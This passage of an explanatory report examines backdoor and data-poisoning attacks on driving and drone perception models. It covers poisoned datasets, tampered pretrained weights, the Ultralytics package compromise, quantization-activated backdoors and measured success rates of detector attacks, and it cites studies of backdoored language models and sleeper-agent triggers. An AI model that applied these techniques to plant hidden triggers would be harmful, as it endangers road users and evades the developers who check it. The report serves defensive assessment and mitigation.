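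A teacher model can also pass on its behaviour more directly. Waymo trains large teacher models and uses them to train smaller student models that can run in the car. A student learns to imitate its teacher on the training examples, so if the teacher has a backdoor and some examples contain the trigger, the student can learn the wrong response too. Without such examples, the student has much less opportunity to learn it, though a developer should still test the student. Waymo also generates better alternatives to poor driving and trains on those, so software can generate the correct driving behaviour as well as the object labels.

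### What in-house control prevents

Companies that collect and label their own data can address many of these concerns. Parsons argues that they control labelling so tightly that an outsider has no natural way to alter the labels, and that review of crowd-sourced or third-party labels is designed to catch the inconsistencies that dirty-label poisoning creates. Yuan describes Tesla's in-house labelling operation as one of the largest in the industry.

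Tight control and review make obvious, deliberate mislabelling unlikely at a well-run company, but they do less to stop someone planting objects in the scenes its cars film. The cars film public streets, and reviewers will accept a correctly labelled car with an unfamiliar object on its roof. An employee with access to the labelling software could also change labels. If a company labels its data with a model built elsewhere, the labelling is in-house only in the sense that the model runs on the company's own systems.

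### Bought footage and public datasets

A developer can also buy recordings. PlusAI sells synchronised camera, LiDAR and radar data from a fleet that has driven more than a million miles, and will collect more on request. NVIDIA and Uber have partnered to gather millions of hours of driving data for training, according to Transport Topics. A seller can alter both scenes and labels before delivery. The buyer can relabel a sample, which should reveal widespread false labels, but it normally cannot return to the street to check whether an object in the footage was really there.

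Public datasets can be poisoned at more points. Some are files on one organisation's server, while others are lists of links to images elsewhere on the web. Whoever controls a linked page can replace its image after the dataset's release, so two developers who download the same list a year apart may train on different data. If the publisher recorded a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) at release, developers can use it to detect the replacement, but it cannot show that the original file was clean.

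*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, assumes that nobody will inspect a large open dataset in full because doing so is usually impractical. The problem is greater for developers with little data of their own, including those who build military drones. Text datasets give a rough idea of how much data an outsider might tamper with. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. The estimate does not apply to driving images, which come from different sources.

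### Synthetic scenes

Once Mobileye finds a weakness, its Genario software generates artificial scenes with similar obstacles in different shapes, positions and weather. If the original obstacle was a planted object, the software could reproduce its features many times. With 20 variations of each clip, the 50 planted clips in the earlier example would become 1,050, counting the originals. The variations might instead blur or remove the detail the attacker needed, so developers would have to test which happens.

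The model that generates simulated scenes can also bring in outside data. Waymo (2026) builds its simulated camera and LiDAR scenes with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an extremely large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says the usual industry practice is to train a simulator only on a company's own road data. The wider training lets Waymo simulate situations its fleet has never met, but it also allows data from outside the fleet to influence those scenes.

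Synthetic scenes often get their labels from the description used to generate them. If the description places a pedestrian at a crossing, the software can label the pedestrian's class and position automatically, so an attacker cannot poison the labels through a human labeller. The label will still be wrong if the generator draws something else. A flaw could also escape testing if the same generator produces both the training and test scenes, so developers need to test on some real recordings that were not used to produce either set.

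### Retraining and federated learning

Retraining a model only on clean data may gradually remove a backdoor. But if the developer keeps adding new recordings to the old dataset, every training run trains the model on the poisoned frames again and can renew the backdoor. Developers therefore need to record where each frame came from and which models were trained on it, or they may remove a backdoor from one release and reintroduce it in the next.

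Federated learning removes the central collection of images. Each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model. If *w* is the current set of weights and *n* vehicles send changes Δ₁ to Δₙ, the new weights are:

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

In federated learning, each vehicle trains the model on its own images and sends only an update to the company's server, which averages it with the others. This protects drivers' privacy, but the company cannot inspect the images or labels, so a malicious participant can falsify both or alter the update directly. With 1,000 vehicles, each update normally counts for 0.1% of the average, but one much larger than the rest can outweigh many honest ones. The server can cap the size of each update, which forces an attacker to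 control more vehicles or take part in more rounds. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, which also prevents it from examining a suspicious update by itself.

BMW, Mercedes-Benz, the Volkswagen Group and Mobileye all describe sending recordings to a central system. Federated learning matters to a buyer only if the supplier uses it.

### Share or absolute count

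In Parsons's main experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.5% meant 16 of 3,260 training frames. In a dataset of one million frames, the same rate would mean 5,000 frames, and getting that many planted scenes into a carmaker's dataset would take considerable effort. An attacker would need about that many to repeat the result if success depends on the share of frames poisoned, but 16 frames, or 0.0016%, might be enough if it depends on the number.

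Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger language model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. Most of the backdoors made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

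Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, probably because clean examples do not contain the trigger and so give the model little evidence against the attacker's rule. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

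Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors that produce low-stakes behaviour. The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the full process that turns a language model into a commercial assistant. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to those experiments, and a different behaviour might need more or fewer examples.

No comparable finding appears to be established for object detectors. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned frames fixed while adding more clean ones. Parsons's main result comes from one training run at one dataset size, so it cannot distinguish the effect of the share of poisoned frames from the effect of their number. Liezenga and colleagues found that their attack on a detector needed a substantial share of poisoned data, which raises doubts about its practicality. But their own collection of vehicle images was small,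 so a large share of it may still be only a modest number of images.

Detectors also learn differently from language models. They usually train on the same images many times, and one image may contain dozens of objects that give the model other things to learn. Parsons's detector trained on its full dataset about 40 times, so it processed the 16 poisoned frames roughly 640 times in total. In a clean-label attack, the trigger also has to compete with the real features of the target class, and more clean data might strengthen those features. The language-model result is a good reason to run the test on detectors, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome.

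Until someone does, a cautious assessment has to consider both possibilities. The difference matters for ordinary checks, such as a random audit of 1% of a million frames:

| Poisoned frames | Share of the dataset | Expected number in the audit | Chance that the audit includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 250 | 0.025% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 50 | Almost 100% |

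An auditor who receives a poisoned frame may not recognise it, because a clean-label frame can look like the kind of rare scene the developer wanted.

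## Downloaded models, outsourced training and software packages

A developer can audit every frame of its own dataset and still end up with a backdoor, because training a perception model usually begins with pretrained weights, the learned parameters of an existing model. In an object detector, these weights often fill the backbone, or encoder, the layers that turn an image into features such as edges, textures and shapes. Those features help with almost any visual task, so a team can download a backbone trained on ordinary photographs, add layers that locate road signs or helipads, and fine-tune the result (train it further) on a smaller dataset of its own. In 2017, Gu and colleagues estimated that training from scratch takes weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning takes a few hours on one. Liezenga and colleagues consider building military detectors without pretrained models or open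 datasets extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

A team can also download a complete object detector, such as a model from the fast and widely used YOLO family. A carmaker may instead buy a sealed module, such as a camera with its own chip that outputs a list of objects but gives no access to the model's weights. A company that designs its own model may rent cloud machines to train it, which keeps the training code under its control. It may also pay a contractor to run the whole job, but the contractor can then change anything.

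*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how they obtain models and data. It found that 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Among those whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% took no data from public sources, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from such sources. Only 9.2% of respondents, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers, so these rates could be quite different among driving companies.

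The same survey suggests why an attacker might prefer to tamper with a model rather than its training data. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their results, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents took that share of their data from public sources; most took either less or far more. An attacker who supplies a backdoored model does not need access to the buyer's data.

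### What control of the weights adds

| | Poisoned data alone | Control of training or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of tampering | Limited by access to the dataset | No limit |
| Training method | The developer's | The attacker's |
| Testing before release | Only on the attacker's own imitation of the model | On the actual model, as often as needed |
| Evidence in the developer's dataset | Poisoned examples | None |
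| Later clean training | Usually none, if the poison is in the final dataset | May weaken or remove the backdoor |

In the outsourced-training scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker can also change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Some recent attacks on detectors depend on this control. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls training, partly because they found data poisoning alone unreliable.

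An attacker who has a model's weights may be able to add a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable AI agent a hidden trigger. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). That result concerns software agents rather than camera-based perception, but other researchers have written backdoors directly into the weights of image classifiers.

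The attacker's main difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, is that a backdoor planted in a pretrained model may not survive what the buyer does to the model afterward.

### The Swedish sign experiment

In 2017, Gu and colleagues ran the classic test of whether a backdoor in a downloaded model survives partial retraining. The attacker trains a US traffic-sign detector on clean and triggered images and publishes it. A user downloads the detector and adapts it to Swedish signs, which the dataset divides into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and retrains the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The attack did not aim for a particular wrong class, so the researchers measured its success by how far accuracy fell when the trigger was present.

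| Swedish sign class | Clean signs, honest model | Clean signs, tampered model | Triggered signs, honest model | Triggered signs, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| Mandatory | 55.3% | 69.0% | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| Prohibitory | 89.7% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Warning | 68.1% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
| Other | 59.3% | 61.4% | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| Average | 72.7% | 74.9% | 70.2% | 61.6% |

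The trigger lowered the tampered model's accuracy by 13.3 points on average and the untampered model's by 2.5, so the tampering accounts for about 11 points of the drop. On clean signs the tampered model scored 2.2 points higher, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked it. The trigger's effect varied considerably by class. On warning signs, it lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in the untampered model and 22.6 in the tampered one, so most of the tampered model's loss would have happened without a backdoor.

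To strengthen the effect, the researchers took the neurons that fired only when the trigger was in view and multiplied their input weights by a fixed factor before the user downloaded the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. With a factor of 100, it fell to 30.8% and 59.4%. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean-sign accuracy at a factor of 20, but 68.3% is 4.4 points below the accuracy of a model without the backdoor. A user who knew what accuracy to expect from such a model might have noticed the drop, especially at the higher factor.

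### When the buyer retrains everything

The Swedish user left the feature-extracting layers unchanged, so the backdoor survived there. Fine-tuning the whole model is more likely to remove a backdoor, and it often defeated older attacks. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite one attack whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% after the user retrained every layer. In their own tests, success rates for earlier attacks fell as low as 1% to 3%.

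Jin and colleagues' new attack works better. The attacker plants a backdoor in an image encoder and then suppresses it, so the published encoder largely ignores the trigger. When the buyer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, the backdoor returns. Jin and colleagues think this happens mainly because the attacker taught the encoder the buyer's likely task together with the backdoor.

In one test on aerial photographs, the attacker used one public collection and the buyer fine-tuned on another. Both contained a "parking lot" class, which the attacker chose as the false answer. With a standard ResNet-50 encoder, adding the trigger switched the answer to "parking lot" on 87.5% of images that showed something else. The best earlier attack of this kind reached 17.9%. The fine-tuned model still had 89% accuracy on clean images.

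This means fine-tuning cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, but the attacker had to know or guess the buyer's type of task and collect similar images. The models classified whole images rather than locating objects, and the researchers added the trigger digitally as a pattern across the image. An attacker at a landing site would have to reproduce that effect in front of a real camera.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted a backdoor in vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. The attack targeted parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. After users fine-tuned the models on clean data, the attack still worked in 79.8% of trials on real-world robot tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method.

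How much fine-tuning helps also depends on the network and the data. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the defender retrained only the final layers, where the attacker had written the backdoor, on a few hundred clean images:

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Stayed above 99% | 93.5% to 40.3% | Stayed above 99% |
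| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.5% to 71.1% | Fell to 3.1% | 95.5% to 63.6% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 75.0% to 4.9% | 60.8% to 21.9% | 70.8% to 56.2% |

The figures are attack success rates before and after 20 passes through the clean images. This training almost completely removed the small convolutional network's backdoor on traffic signs but left it in place on everyday objects, so a developer cannot predict the outcome from the architecture alone. Accuracy on clean images is also a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR-10, that network's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the 80.2% of an untampered model, but the backdoor remained fully effective.

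Training a fresh student model to imitate a downloaded teacher can remove conventional backdoors. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that artificial triggers worked almost perfectly on the teacher but almost never on a student trained with clean images, because conventional backdoors rely on internal features that clean images seldom activate. When the researchers built a backdoor on features that clean images regularly activate, the student inherited it.

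### Compression for onboard chips

Before a model goes into a car or drone, engineers usually convert it to a format that suits the onboard chip and compress it. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit scheme might divide the range from −1.27 to 1.27 into steps of 0.01, so a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Rounding errors this small rarely affect the main task, and they do not seem to affect a backdoor much either. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) used the BadNets method to backdoor classifiers for German traffic signs and everyday objects. The attack success rate stayed above 99% at 8 bits and above 90% in simulated 4-bit quantization.

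Compressing a model can also activate a backdoor. One compression method, quantization, rounds the weights, so that 0.116 and 0.124 might both become 0.12. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same compressed model, and some of them behave differently from it. An attacker can use this to release a model whose backdoor stays inactive until someone compresses it. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor's success rate was negligible at 32 bits but rose sharply after 8-bit quantization. Pruning, which deletes the weights that contribute least, also activated the backdoor. In most of the networks, removing 10% of the weights did so reliably.

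A buyer who tests only the full-precision model would miss such an attack. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for language models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. They found that whether a backdoor survived depended on the quantization method and the model's architecture, and that the number of bits did not determine it. The safest test therefore uses the exact file that the vehicle will run, on the same type of chip.

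### Malicious code is a different danger

Many model files can carry program code as well as weights. Pickle, a Python format that the PyTorch software library has long used to store models, allows a file to run commands on the developer's computer as soon as it loads. A malware scanner can find these commands, and a file format that holds only numbers can keep them out. Neither measure detects a learned backdoor, which is stored in the weights and does nothing when the file loads.

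The best-documented attack on a vision package was of the first kind. In December 2024, an attacker inserted malicious code into Ultralytics, a package developers use to train and run YOLO detectors. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by the Python package index PyPI, describes two rounds. The attacker first tampered with a cache in the project's automated build process on GitHub, so the process published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with the malicious code. Later, the attacker used an old, unrevoked access token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly. The developers had patched the underlying flaw in August 2024 but reintroduced it ten days after announcing the fix, according to *github actions security in python packages* (2026).

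Three of the four compromised versions of the Ultralytics package installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Version 8.3.45 instead copied the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The attack did not plant a perception backdoor. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found edits to the Python source code and no sign of a malicious model file.

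The attack could have done more than steal data, because code that runs on a training machine can generally alter the images, labels and weights stored there. Some of the stolen data came from Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker, two cloud services where people train models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead AI coding agents to run malicious code.

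Unsafe files are common. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 public projects. They also analysed the recurring ways developers loaded these models, and none included a check of the model's origin.

A flag does not prove malice, however. Developers fine-tuned Ultralytics' YOLO11 more often than any other flagged model, producing 100 direct descendants, but Schulz and colleagues had earlier judged the warnings on several Ultralytics models to be false alarms. The scanner's database has a category named "backdoor", but it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. A clean scan is little evidence that the learned weights are safe, and developers may read too much into it. In a survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading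 Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable using a site with security scanners.

### What provenance controls prove

Provenance is the record of where a model came from and who has handled it. The main controls check different things, so a buyer who relies on only one may leave the others unchecked.

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
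|---|---|---|
| Hash (checksum) | The file matches the one from which someone computed the hash | Whether that file was clean |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether the signer was honest, careful and in sole possession of the key |
| Build attestation | Which automated process produced a package | Whether someone had tampered with that process |
| Reproducible training | The stated data and code produce these weights | Whether the data and code were clean |
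| Bill of materials | What the supplier says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Supplier contract | What the supplier must do, and who pays if it does not | Whether the supplier has complied |

A hash helps only if somebody checks it against a trustworthy copy, because an attacker who can edit the download page can also replace the hash posted there. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pretrained models. One model did not match its published hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The likely cause was a forgotten update, but a substituted model could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

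The Ultralytics case shows the limits of attestations. The first two malicious versions had genuine attestations because the project's real build process had published them. The later two had none, which helped investigators work out that the attacker had used a stolen token. PyPI advises developers to pin each package to an exact version and checksum. This would have protected teams that had pinned an earlier release, but not those that pinned 8.3.41, who would have reinstalled the miner each time.

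Reproducible training is the strongest check on a contractor. The customer, or a laboratory it trusts, repeats the training from the declared data, code and settings and compares the results. This can expose a contractor who secretly added poisoned images or edited the weights afterwards. If the declared dataset already contains poisoned frames, however, the second run will reproduce the backdoor. Repeating the training costs as much as the original, and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the weights can differ slightly even without tampering. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how much difference to accept.

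A bill of materials matters most after someone discovers a problem, such as a backdoor in a backbone. If it records the hash of every dataset, pretrained model and software package behind each release, the manufacturer can identify the affected vehicles in minutes. Without it, the manufacturer has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs. Public listings are a poor substitute. Nguyen and colleagues reconstructed family trees from the parent models that uploaders declared. In one family of 24 models descended from a flagged text classifier, most had never been scanned.

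A contract may be the only way to make the supplier of a sealed module provide a bill of materials, let an independent laboratory inspect the weights, and retrain the model if a backdoor is found. It needs to cover updates too, because new weights sent over the air can introduce a backdoor into a module that had none when it was delivered. Some governments also restrict vehicle software and drones by country of origin.

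## How well backdoors work on camera models for signs, objects and lanes

A backdoor in a camera model can cause harm on the road only if a physical trigger activates it at the distances, angles and light levels found there. Much of the early research used image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, but cars and drones mostly use object detectors. Researchers at first tested backdoored detectors mainly on digitally altered photographs. Later tests with real signs and trigger objects have given much less consistent results.

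### Why detectors are harder to backdoor

A backdoored classifier only has to learn to link the trigger to a label for the picture. A detector may have a dozen cars, signs and pedestrians in view, so it also has to learn which of them the trigger affects.

The trigger's size and position in the image change too. A sticker that spans 50 pixels when the car is close may span only 10 from further away. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, to label every object "person" when a 50-pixel trigger appeared in the top left corner of the image. The attack success rate was 87% at that size, about 70% when they doubled the trigger's width, and below 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels. In a related test, they trained models with a trigger in the same corner, then moved it through 144 positions across the image and found an average success rate of about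 4%.

An attacker can make a backdoor less sensitive to the trigger's size by varying that size during training. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues retested an earlier clean-label attack that hides objects from Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the 2017 stop-sign experiment. The attack hid 62% of objects when the trigger was the same size as in training, but 38% when the trigger was scaled to each object. When the model was trained with triggers of random sizes, the attack hid 62% in both cases.

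Many detectors produce several candidate boxes for one object, then use non-maximum suppression to keep only the most confident box in each overlapping group. Programs often run this step separately for each class, so a backdoor can add a "speed limit" box to a stop sign and still fail to remove the "stop" box. To hide the sign, the backdoor has to push every candidate box for it below the detector's confidence threshold.

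### The four aims in BadDet

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, named four things an attacker might want from a detector, and later studies still use their terms.

| Aim | Effect of the trigger | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A box appears around an object that does not exist | The car brakes for a "person" on an empty motorway |
| Regional misclassification | One object near the trigger gets the attacker's class | The car reads a stop sign as a speed limit |
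| Global misclassification | Every object in the image gets the attacker's class | The car treats all the traffic around it as pedestrians |
| Object disappearance | An object near the trigger gets no box | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |

Chan and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a dataset with a small portion of false images and labels but has no access to the training. They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on two public collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO, with digitally inserted triggers. They reported high success on both detectors, and fine-tuning on another clean dataset did not remove the backdoor. They expected the attacks to work in the physical world too, which later studies tested.

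Most of that later work concerns regional misclassification and disappearance. Dunnett and colleagues left object generation out of their redesign because they think existing methods already do it well.

### Pasted triggers and real ones

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticised earlier detector attacks for working well only in digital tests. The broadest challenge came from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They placed real trigger objects in real scenes and filmed them from moving cars and drones. They tested several detector designs on two tasks, recognising traffic signs and recognising vehicles.

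Doan and colleagues' main finding was that pasting triggers digitally into the training images, which works for classifiers, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. Their new method, Morphing, produced effective attacks by adding objects with photographed triggers to the training scenes. It also worked when the labels were correct. The defences they tried were poorly suited to stopping it.

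Videos on Doan and colleagues' project website show a detector misclassifying stop, give-way, keep-left and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In other videos, it fails to detect several of the same signs. The recordings are much stronger evidence than a single photograph of a Post-it note, but they demonstrate only the detector's output and do not show how a car would respond.

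A January 2026 study qualifies the finding about pasted triggers from two years earlier. Dunnett and colleagues trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a large collection of street images, using pasted blue squares as triggers. They then tested the detectors on Doan and colleagues' images of real signs with real triggers. With the BadDet method, misclassification attacks succeeded 93% to 97% of the time on digital triggers and 80% to 94% of the time on real ones. Backdoors trained with pasted triggers therefore also worked with real triggers, at least for this task and this simple trigger.

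Morphing did worse in the same comparison, with success rates of 42% to 77% on the real signs. Unlike the other methods, it had a higher success rate on real signs than on digital ones for all four detectors when the trigger was in a fixed position, as expected for a method built around photographed triggers. Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt parts of Morphing, so their figures don't show how well the original performed in Doan and colleagues' own tests.

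### When the correct box survives

The attack success rate counts an attack as successful whenever the detector reports the attacker's class for a triggered object, even if it also reports the correct one. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects for which the detector still reports the correct class. If a detector labels 90 of 100 triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, and still labels 70 of the 100 as stop signs, the attack success rate is 90% and the true detection rate is 70%.

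*BadDet+* aims to create a backdoor that replaces the correct answer. During training, it adds a penalty whenever the model confidently assigns the correct class to an object with the trigger. The table shows the results on real signs with the trigger in fixed positions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the true detection rate.

| Detector | BadDet | Morphing | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
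| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% / 99.0% | 75.7% / 84.0% | 89.8% / 26.8% |
| FCOS | 79.8% / 81.2% | 76.7% / 82.7% | 85.2% / 44.4% |
| DINO | 79.8% / 22.2% | 42.1% / 34.3% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% / 21.8% | 73.7% / 30.1% | 67.7% / 30.9% |

BadDet's attack had its highest success rate, 94%, on Faster R-CNN, but its attack on YOLOv5 left the car with much less correct information. Faster R-CNN still reported the correct class for 99% of the triggered signs, so at least 93% of the signs received both labels and at most 1% received only the wrong one. With YOLOv5, at least 60% of the signs received only the wrong label.

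What happens next depends on how the planner, or the software that feeds it, handles two boxes on one sign. Suppose they are "stop" and "speed limit 110":

- If the software acts on every sign it receives, the car stops, and the false speed limit matters only once it drives on.
- If it keeps only the more confident box, the car may never register the stop sign. The true detection rate does not show which box would win.
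- If it discards contradictory readings, the car behaves as if there were no sign, unless a map marks the stop line.

A correct label doesn't prevent harm if a trigger makes the detector add a false label that the vehicle acts on. For example, if the detector reports a speed-limit sign as both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign, a cautious planner will brake for the stop sign.

These rates are also per image. At YOLOv5's rate of 22%, a car that stores a stop sign in memory after one correct reading would register the sign on between 22% and about 91% of ten-frame approaches, depending on how alike the frames are.

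### Making objects disappear

For disappearance attacks, the attack success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector fails to report. Attacks that only alter data are much less successful by this measure. The next table compares three methods on the digital test images and on the real signs. In the simplest method, the attacker adds triggers to training objects and deletes their labels.

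| Detector | Deleted labels: digital, real | Morphing: digital, real | BadDet+: digital, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2%, 0.5% | 12.9%, 7.7% | 94.9%, 62.0% |
| FCOS | 59.0%, 14.5% | 13.2%, 15.2% | 93.8%, 59.6% |
| DINO | 94.4%, 70.3% | 64.3%, 54.9% | 97.8%, 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1%, 35.5% | 54.4%, 50.7% | 93.0%, 65.6% |

BadDet+'s success rate fell by between 13 and 34 percentage points when the triggers were real instead of digital, but it still hid well over half of the real signs from every detector.

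The trigger's placement also affects how well an attack works. Deleting labels hid 65% of digital signs from YOLOv5 when the trigger stayed in the same place on the sign, but only 17% when its position varied. BadDet+'s rate fell only from 93% to 87%. The trigger's colour made little difference in tests on two of the detectors, so an inspector could not narrow the search to stickers of one colour.

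Earlier studies often missed these failures because they measured disappearance by the fall in mean average precision (mAP) on triggered images. Misplaced boxes, duplicates and wrong classes also lower mAP. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated one earlier attack on COCO, Faster R-CNN missed only 44% of the objects, although its mAP fell to 3.75, low enough to suggest that it had missed nearly all of them.

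### Why the detector's design matters

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to how each one is trained. During training, software matches the model's predictions to the labelled objects and corrects the matched predictions. By their account, Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several predictions to one object, so a false label's effect is spread over all of them and some still give the correct class. DINO and YOLOv5 concentrate the correction on one prediction, which makes the correct class easier to replace. YOLOv5's training also penalises even a modest score for the original class, which may be why the extra penalty in BadDet+ made misclassification slightly worse on that model.

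Making an object disappear is harder because the attacker has to get the model to treat it as background. A detector makes a huge number of background predictions for every image, so a few poisoned objects have little influence on the total. This explanation fits the results, but Dunnett and colleagues inferred it from four detectors that differ in many other ways.

Faster R-CNN resisted attacks on the data but lost most of that advantage once the attacker controlled the training, so a buyer can't conclude that it is the safe choice.

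### How much access these attacks need

Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who only publishes data. BadDet+ requires an attacker who can change the training procedure, such as a contractor or the supplier of a pretrained model. It poisons 50% of the images, with one triggered object in each.

Dunnett and colleagues consider poisoned data alone unreliable, based on tests of the older attacks at higher poisoning rates. BadDet replaced the correct class on DINO and YOLOv5 only at rates above 50%. FCOS and Faster R-CNN produced some duplicate detections even when the attacker poisoned every suitable image. For attacks meant to make objects disappear, higher rates mostly lowered accuracy on clean images without making the attacks reliable.

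These attacks can do harm even though their results are fairly described as "unreliable". Deleting labels hid 70% of the real signs from DINO without any change to the training procedure. An attacker who knows that a developer uses a similar detector might need to tamper only with the data, though with a large part of it. A dishonest dataset seller could alter that much of the data, but someone who places objects along a road for collection cars to film could hardly do so.

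Fine-tuning on a small set of clean images did not reliably remove the backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues used about 50 and 100 images, roughly 2% and 4% of the sign dataset, and repeated each test ten times with different images. With 100 images, BadDet+ still hid more than 40% of triggered signs in most cases. Misclassification backdoors also generally survived. Compressing the camera image before detection, which can blur a trigger, failed too. Misclassification still succeeded more than 60% of the time at the most favourable setting.

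A later paper from the same group, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), describes a repair that works better. It alters clean images so that the detector misreads an object, then trains the detector to give the right answer anyway. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. With 100 clean sign images, about 5% of the training data, the median attack success rate fell to 3.7%, compared with 65.3% for the best of the older repairs. The detector's mAP on clean images fell by up to a tenth.

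That median combines both kinds of attack. The median for disappearance alone was still 25%, so a repaired sign detector might miss one triggered sign in four. The combined median was 16% on Pascal VOC, whose photographs are more varied. The method does not cover phantom objects.

### Lane detection

A lane detector returns each lane line as a series of points instead of a box. An attacker might want the lines to vanish, shift sideways or bend. Shifting or bending them could be more dangerous than removing them, because the car still receives a plausible lane and may not hand control back to the driver.

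The first attack of this kind, in 2022, used traffic cones as the trigger. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared their own version of that attack with a new method that uses an image generator to blend a trigger, such as a patch of mud, into the road scene. Their attacker can alter the training data and knows which model the victim will use. They poisoned 10% of the images in two public datasets, CULane (busy urban streets) and TuSimple (highways). The table gives results from digital tests, averaged over the attack's different aims.

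| Lane detector | Urban: 2022 method | Urban: new method | Highway: 2022 method | Highway: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.7% | 76.4% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 63.3% | 66.5% | 59.8% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 67.1% | 70.7% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 69.1% | 73.4% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

For shifted and bent lanes, these rates measure the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. For vanished lanes, they measure the share of lines that disappear. A rate of 76% therefore doesn't mean that the attack worked on 76% of images. The attack was designed to shift the lanes by 60 pixels, well outside the 20-pixel tolerance, so the ordinary small errors of a model without a backdoor would rarely count as successes.

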